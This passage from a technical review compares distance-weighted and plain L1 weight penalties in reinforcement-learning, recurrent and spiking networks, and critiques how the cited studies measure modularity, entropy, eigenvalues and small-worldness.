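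The performance of the remaining module is more informative. An agent that can move only vertically or only horizontally can reach the goal only if it starts in the goal's column or row, respectively. In a 4 × 4 grid, three of the goal's 15 possible positions meet this condition, so the highest possible return is about 0.2. The policies with one module disabled achieved 0.151 and 0.176, roughly 75% and 88% of that limit. About 8% of their steps led to failure, slightly less than for the original policy. An agent that moved up and down at random would hit a ball on about 15% of its steps, assuming the balls were equally likely to be anywhere else. The remaining module was therefore still steering the agent and avoiding some of the balls.

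This supports the claim that the two modules work fairly independently, but the test covers only a policy trained with distance weighting. Repeating it on a policy trained with a uniform penalty, at the same return and sparsity, would show whether distance weighting contributed to that independence. It would also be fairer to disable a module by replacing its hidden neurons' activity with the average and leaving the output neurons alone.

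### Small policies and tasks that split by axis

A policy with about a hundred remaining weights is small enough to read without finding modules first. Modules would be more useful in a policy too large to draw, because someone could study each part separately. Soligo and colleagues automate the search for modules partly for this reason. The grid policies don't show how length weighting would affect a network with thousands of active neurons, where local wiring could produce many overlapping groups with no clear boundaries.

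The grid tasks are also unusually favorable to modules. The inputs come as separate coordinates, and each action moves the agent along one of only two or three axes. The only task tested without this structure is the video game Pong, in an appendix. If a task required every action to depend on every input in a complicated way, a penalty that favored separate modules might reduce return considerably or produce modules with no clear meaning.

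Tasks with such obvious parts may not need distance weighting either. With the noise-based penalty of Qian and colleagues, networks form one module per function without using neuron positions, and can still learn tasks that don't divide. However, the training data needed for modules to emerge grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. A network given the task's division in advance could learn from far fewer examples. Separating two or three axes is therefore an easy case, and it provides little evidence about whether length weighting could separate ten skills in a more complicated environment.

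The best degree of separation also varies between tasks. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) built policies with a module for each action and found that complete separation helped most on one control task but made no difference on another.

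## Spatial recurrent and spiking networks with an L1 control group

Some neuroscientists train networks with length-weighted penalties to find out why brains are organized as they are. If a network develops brain-like features only when long connections are penalized more than short ones, pressure to keep connections short may help explain those features in brains. Several of these studies use plain L1 networks as the control.

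### Distance multiplied by communicability

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, gave the neurons of a recurrent network fixed positions in three-dimensional space. Their penalty multiplies each weight by two factors:

penalty = λ Σ |w| D C

D is the straight-line distance between the two neurons. C is their communicability, which measures how easily signals can pass between them over all routes through the network. To calculate it, take the matrix of absolute weights and divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two neurons' total connection strengths. If M is the resulting matrix and I is the identity matrix,

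C = exp(M) = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …

M holds the direct connections, M² the two-step routes and M³ the three-step routes, and longer routes count for less. In a chain of three neurons joined by connections of strength 1, communicability is 0.83 between neighbors and 0.27 between the two end neurons, which have no direct connection. The penalty is heaviest on long connections between neurons with high communicability.

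The task resembles a single step of navigation. For 20 time steps, the inputs show a goal in one of the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid. After a 10-step delay, they show two possible moves for another 20 steps, and the network must choose the move that ends closer to the goal. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy among all four directions and 50% between the two moves shown.

Achterberg and colleagues found that their networks became modular, with neurons of similar function close together. Many neurons responded to combinations of task variables, as neurons in the primate cortex do. The networks were more modular than L1 networks. But their penalty differs from L1 in two ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the distances caused the extra modularity.

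Communicability on its own doesn't obviously favor modules. With six connections of strength 1, six neurons can form two separate triangles or one ring. The communicability along each connection is 0.70 in the triangles and 0.57 in the ring, because each pair in a triangle also has a two-step route through the third neuron. Without the distance factor, the penalty is about a quarter higher for the triangles, which have a Newman modularity (Q) of 0.5, than for the ring, whose best Q is 0.17. Distance could reverse this difference if each triangle's neurons sat close together.

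### Four penalties on the same networks

In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues separated the effects of distance and communicability by comparing four penalties: plain L1, distance only, communicability only, and both together. For each penalty, they trained 1,000 networks on the navigation task with gradually increasing λ. Each network had 100 neurons on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid, and every neuron received inputs and fed the outputs.

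The four penalties differ greatly in scale. In a dense network with equal weights and grid positions one unit apart, they multiply each weight by these factors (self-connections excluded):

| Penalty | Shortest connection | Average connection | Longest connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 1 | 3.06 | 6.40 |
| Communicability only | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Both | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.111 |

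At the same λ, L1 would start 19 times as strong as the combined penalty. The communicability factor also changes during training. If each neuron keeps ten connections of equal strength to random partners, the factor on those connections rises from 0.017 to about 0.11. The penalty per unit of weight therefore rises as the network gets sparser, whereas under L1 it stays the same. No single λ can match the two penalties throughout training, so it makes sense to compare them over a range of strengths, as Sheeran and colleagues do.

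They also trained 100 spiking networks with each penalty. Spiking neurons build up a charge from their inputs and send a brief pulse when it crosses a threshold, much as biological neurons do. The networks had to sort recordings of the digits zero to nine, spoken in English and German, into 20 classes.

Sheeran and colleagues present only networks that reached at least 90% accuracy on the navigation task or 45% on the spoken digits, where chance is 5%. Such thresholds keep failed networks out of the structural comparison. They also hide part of the harm a penalty does to performance, because when a method fails more often, more of its networks are excluded but the accuracy of the rest doesn't drop.

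The combined penalty gave a higher Q than L1 on both tasks. Q rose during training under both penalties, so the L1 networks also became more modular as they learned.

### Weight entropy

The clearer difference was in weight entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its strength over its connections. If p is each connection's share of the total strength, the entropy is proportional to −Σ p log₂ p. Four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them has 97% of the strength and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits.

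Networks whose penalty included both distance and communicability had lower entropy than L1 networks, and the more modular they were, the lower their entropy. Modular L1 networks had high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that L1 can produce many different modular networks, while the spatial penalty restricts training to a narrower set.

Distance seems to be responsible for the low entropy, since the networks with distance alone had the lowest entropy of the four groups. The main text does not report modularity (Q) or eigenvalues for the distance-only group, so the effect of distance on Q cannot be separated from that of communicability from these results.

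Low entropy alone isn't evidence of modules, because shuffling the weights among a neuron's connections leaves the entropy unchanged but can destroy any modules. Length weighting could lower the entropy just by breaking ties, as in the earlier example of two neurons with identical activity. Random lengths would do the same, and none of the four groups has a shuffled-distance control.

The weights follow the geometry to some extent. With the combined penalty, the correlation between a connection's length and its share of the strength weakened from −0.43 halfway through training to −0.28 at the end. The variation in strength accounted for by length fell from about 18% to about 8%.

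Beyh and colleagues saw a similar reversal in their recurrent networks, which were laid out like the human cortex. The match between the weights and the cortical distances rose steeply while accuracy was still zero, then fell as the networks learned their memory task. Length penalties may therefore have their largest effect early in training, before the prediction error favors particular long connections. If so, measuring only finished networks would understate how much the geometry influenced the solution they learned.

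### Eigenvalues and free self-connections

Sheeran and colleagues also compare the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights. Without the nonlinear function, each eigenvalue is the factor by which one time step multiplies a particular pattern of activity. A real eigenvalue makes the pattern grow, shrink or change sign, while a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it rotate through a cycle.

As the combined penalty got stronger, the eigenvalues moved onto the real line and spread out along it. The largest one was smaller than in L1 networks, and the sizes were more evenly distributed. Sheeran and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues become real because distance is symmetric. The connections from neuron 1 to neuron 2 and back have the same length, so they tend to survive or disappear together, and a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues.

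Equal lengths don't guarantee a symmetric matrix, however, because the penalty doesn't depend on the sign of a weight. Two neurons that excite each other with strength 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. If one excites and the other inhibits with the same strength, the penalty is unchanged but the eigenvalues are imaginary.

Self-connections could also explain this. A neuron's distance from itself is zero, so the printed formula does not penalize self-connections at any λ. A strong penalty could remove most other recurrent connections and leave the self-connections intact. If three neurons had only self-connections, of strength 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, those numbers would be the eigenvalues, all real and well spread out. L1 penalizes self-connections like any others, so it would not produce the same change.

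Unpenalized self-connections could also lower the weight entropy by concentrating strength in 100 of the 10,000 recurrent weights. They might be enough for much of the task, as they were for the 20 cognitive tasks in Khona and colleagues' study. Sheeran and colleagues could test this explanation by penalizing self-connections as much as the shortest connections, or by leaving the diagonal of the weight matrix out of their measures. The recurrent networks of Liu and colleagues don't have this problem, because their penalty keeps a uniform L1 term.

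### What small-worldness measures

Achterberg and colleagues describe their networks as small-world, another feature of brains. A small-world network has dense local neighborhoods, yet a signal can get from any neuron to any other in a few steps. The usual score compares the network with random networks of the same size and density:

σ = (clustering / random clustering) / (path length / random path length)

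Clustering is the fraction of pairs of a neuron's partners that are connected to each other, averaged over all neurons. Path length is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two neurons. A small-worldness score above 1 is usually taken as a sign of a small-world network.

A length-weighted penalty tends to raise clustering simply because it favors local connections. If a neuron connects only to its neighbors, those neighbors are close to each other and so are likely to be connected too. In a ring of 100 neurons, each connected to its ten nearest neighbors, the clustering is 0.67, against about 0.10 in a random network, and the path length is 5.5 steps, against about 2.2. This gives σ ≈ 2.7, even though the ring has no shortcuts. A network can therefore have a high σ just because its connections are local.

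Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, use a stricter definition, which the ring does not meet. In addition to σ above 1, they require higher clustering than in a random network and a path length close to that of a random network.

### When the L1 control fails to learn

The recurrent networks of Shakiba and colleagues show how unreliable an L1 control can be. The networks have 312 neurons, with positions taken from mouse visual cortex. All versions use the same penalty strength, λ = 0.3, which the researchers chose in pilot runs, but the penalties differ in scale. In a dense network of this size, multiplying by communicability makes the penalty about 180 times weaker.

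Read literally, the L1 penalty starts at about 0.3 × 97,344 × 0.045 ≈ 1,300, since there are 97,344 starting weights with an average absolute value of about 0.045. A network that guesses among four answers has a prediction error of about 1.4, so early training would do little except shrink the recurrent weights.

The accuracies are consistent with this. The earlier scores of 0.625 with L1 and 0.628 with grid distances come from the navigation task, and their 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs are no more than 0.005 wide, so nearly every run must have stopped at about the same partial solution. The tiny difference between the two penalties therefore comes from networks that mostly failed to learn the task, and it is weak evidence of how a distance penalty affects performance in networks that do learn it.

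With the real positions and no communicability, the average rose to 0.787, but the interval widened to 0.700–0.874. The average and interval would be almost exactly the same if about nine of the 20 runs had solved the task completely and the others had stopped at 0.625. Real positions may therefore have made training more likely to escape the partial solution, rather than improving every network a little.

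A weaker penalty could produce the same effect. Shakiba and colleagues rescaled the real coordinates to run from 0 to 1 along each axis, so the average distance between neurons is about 0.66 if they fill the box evenly. If the grid positions were one unit apart, as in a standard layout, the average distance would be above 4. Of the three networks, the one with the real layout would then have the weakest penalty and the one with the grid the strongest. Dividing each set of distances by its average would remove this difference.

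The structural measures are also hard to interpret when training has suppressed the recurrent weights. Shakiba and colleagues keep the strongest 10% of connections in each network and treat them as equal, so there is always a network to measure, even if its strongest weights are close to zero. The less constrained versions had a Q of about 0.1, roughly what a random network of this density would have. For the L1 networks, this value may reflect leftover fluctuations in weights that have no influence on the output.

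The highest Q, about 0.4 to 0.5, appeared in three versions that combined the real positions with the communicability factor. One of them, which started from ordinary random weights, learned the two other tasks well, with accuracies of 0.812 and 0.939, but scored only 0.628 on the navigation task. Another version scored 0.985 on the navigation task and had concentrated weights, but its modules were much weaker and its σ was close to 1. It started from weights based on recorded brain activity, and its penalty matched the overall distribution of communicability to that of the mouse cortex instead of multiplying each weight by communicability. Low entropy, modularity and accuracy evidently do not always occur together.

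Shakiba and colleagues include a shuffled control, but they shuffle the starting weights derived from brain activity rather than the distances, so it doesn't test whether the penalty's effect depends on real geometry. Shuffling didn't significantly reduce accuracy, so the match between those weights and the neurons' positions wasn't essential.

### Accuracy as the penalty gets stronger

In *Paying the Price for Reach*, Aslan and Nitschke measured the accuracy of networks of 50, 100 and 200 neurons under the combined penalty, at many strengths (λ between 0.01 and 0.25) and with 20 runs per setting. Each network receives one of four seasons as input and, after a delay, one of six food colors. It must then decide whether the food is safe to eat. Yellow is always safe, black is never safe, and each of the other four colors is safe in only one season.

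All three network sizes had perfect or nearly perfect average accuracy at their best λ, which was between 0.01 and 0.05. With stronger penalties, the smallest networks stayed above 0.90, but the largest fell to 0.883 at λ = 0.16 and rose back to 0.913 at λ = 0.25.

These losses are more serious than they look, because a network can do well without remembering the season. A network that always accepts yellow and rejects everything else is right every time for yellow and black and three-quarters of the time for the other four colors. If all combinations are equally common, its accuracy is 0.833. An accuracy of 0.883 is therefore only 30% of the way from that score to a perfect one. The average could also combine runs that solved the task with runs that did not use the season.

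Aslan and Nitschke found no significant difference in accuracy between the sizes at any λ. But that test compares networks with the same λ, so it doesn't show that a stronger penalty is harmless. They recommend λ between 0.05 and 0.10 for efficient wiring without much loss of accuracy.

The gain in modularity (Q) was small. In networks of 100 and 200 neurons, Q rose with λ to between 0.15 and 0.18, well below Newman's benchmark of 0.3. In networks of 50 neurons, Q was about 0.26 at weak penalties, then fell and rose again as λ increased. Over much of the range, network size therefore affected Q more than the penalty did. The same λ also gives a different penalty at each size, because the communicability factor in a dense network is four times as large with 50 neurons as with 200.

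Connections became shorter as λ increased, though a few long ones survived even the strongest penalty. Total weight fell steeply at first, then leveled off or rose slightly, perhaps because the network depended more on each remaining connection. Without an L1 group, the study can't show how much of the loss in accuracy or the gain in modularity came from sparsity alone.

Beyh and colleagues estimate more cleanly what is lost by adding a spatial constraint, though their baseline is L2 instead of L1. Their spatial term is one minus the correlation between the weights and the closeness of the regions. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves this term unchanged, so it can favor short connections without pushing all the weights toward zero.

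| Network | Accuracy | Training rounds until accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 92.0 ± 1.5% | 4,019 ± 615 |
| Restricted inputs and outputs | 74.3 ± 6.3% | 21,150 ± 8,348 |
| Restricted, with geometry | 75.9 ± 10.2% | 11,729 ± 4,834 |

Restricting the inputs and outputs to particular brain regions lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Adding the geometry didn't lower it further, and the networks learned almost twice as fast. Much of the accuracy lost under other length-weighted penalties may therefore come from shrinking the weights rather than from favoring short connections. However, the comparison covers only one task, and the spatial term doesn't make the networks sparse.

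### Spiking networks that learn their positions

In the networks so far, a neuron's position affects only the penalty, but in the spiking networks of Mészáros and colleagues, it also affects timing, because a pulse takes longer to reach a more distant neuron. Training adjusts the neurons' positions along with the weights. It moves two neurons apart if a later pulse would reduce the prediction error, and closer together if an earlier one would. In a two-dimensional layer of 128 neurons, 256 coordinates set all 16,384 delays. On the spoken digits, these networks performed about as well as networks that learned each delay separately.

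This changes the role of the L1 control, because exchanging two neurons' positions after training now changes their timing and can change the network's answer.

Neurons' positions can also become related to their input weights without a distance penalty. In the first version of the study, Mészáros and colleagues predicted each neuron's coordinates from its input weights. The weights explained about 7% of the variation in position before training. After training, they explained 78–82% with no penalty, 59–72% with L1 and 60–61% with the distance-weighted penalty. Neurons with similar inputs therefore ended up close together under all three conditions. In the recurrent networks of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, this spatial order appeared only with a distance penalty.

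Even the preference for short connections can arise without a penalty. When Mészáros and colleagues removed the longest 5% to 30% of connections from unpenalized networks, it harmed networks with learned positions less than those with separately learned delays. Removing connections at random or by weight affected both about equally.

The paper tests the distance penalty by training networks with plain L1 and with L1 multiplied by distance. The first version acknowledged that using the same λ for both was unfair, particularly because the distances changed during training. The revised version divides each distance by the current average, so the distance factors always average 1. It also leaves the penalty out of the position updates, because neurons could otherwise lower it just by moving closer together.

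This is one of the better-matched comparisons with L1, but it still shrinks short connections less than L1 would. If the neurons spread out evenly around the edge of a circle, a connection between neighbors has a factor of about 0.04, and the longest possible connection has a factor of only 1.57. The distance weighting then mainly reduces the penalty on connections between neighbors. Self-connections are also unpenalized here.

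Mészáros and colleagues plot accuracy and sparsity against λ, averaged over 20 seeds, but don't give numbers for the accuracy lost at each strength. In the first version, they chose settings by the accuracy that remained after deleting the weakest 90% of connections without retraining. This criterion favors weaker penalties than a search for the highest modularity would, and they suggest this is a likely reason they found smaller structural differences than Sheeran and colleagues did.

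### Different measures, different winners

Whether the distance cost makes these spiking networks more organized than L1 depends on the measure:

| Measure | Result as the penalty gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Newman modularity | keeps rising only with the distance cost |
| Weighted clustering | rises, and is higher with plain L1 |
| Weight entropy | lowest with the distance cost; rises without it at strong penalties |
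| Weighted path length | falls well below the random level |

Modularity (Q) and clustering measure different patterns, so they can rank the same networks differently. Five neurons that all connect to one another have a clustering of 1, the maximum, but a Q of 0 because they form a single group. Two separate rings of four neurons have a Q of 0.5 but no clustering, because no neuron's partners are connected to each other. An L1 network that kept one small, densely connected group could therefore have higher clustering but lower Q than a network with several looser groups.

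The path lengths are also evidence against calling the strongly penalized networks small-world under the stricter definition. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that these networks may consist of several small populations working separately. Such networks would be modular but would lack the links between groups that make a small-world network useful for combining information.

At extreme values of λ, the networks without the distance cost can classify the digits without their recurrent weights, using only the inputs to the hidden neurons and the connections to the outputs. Q doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the relative strengths of the recurrent weights. Dividing them all by 1,000 leaves Q unchanged, even if they become too small to affect any pulse.

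If a network doesn't use its recurrent connections, its modularity score describes unused wiring. Networks trained with the distance penalty could score higher partly because they still use these connections. Setting the recurrent weights to zero and measuring the drop in accuracy would show which networks have working connections to compare.
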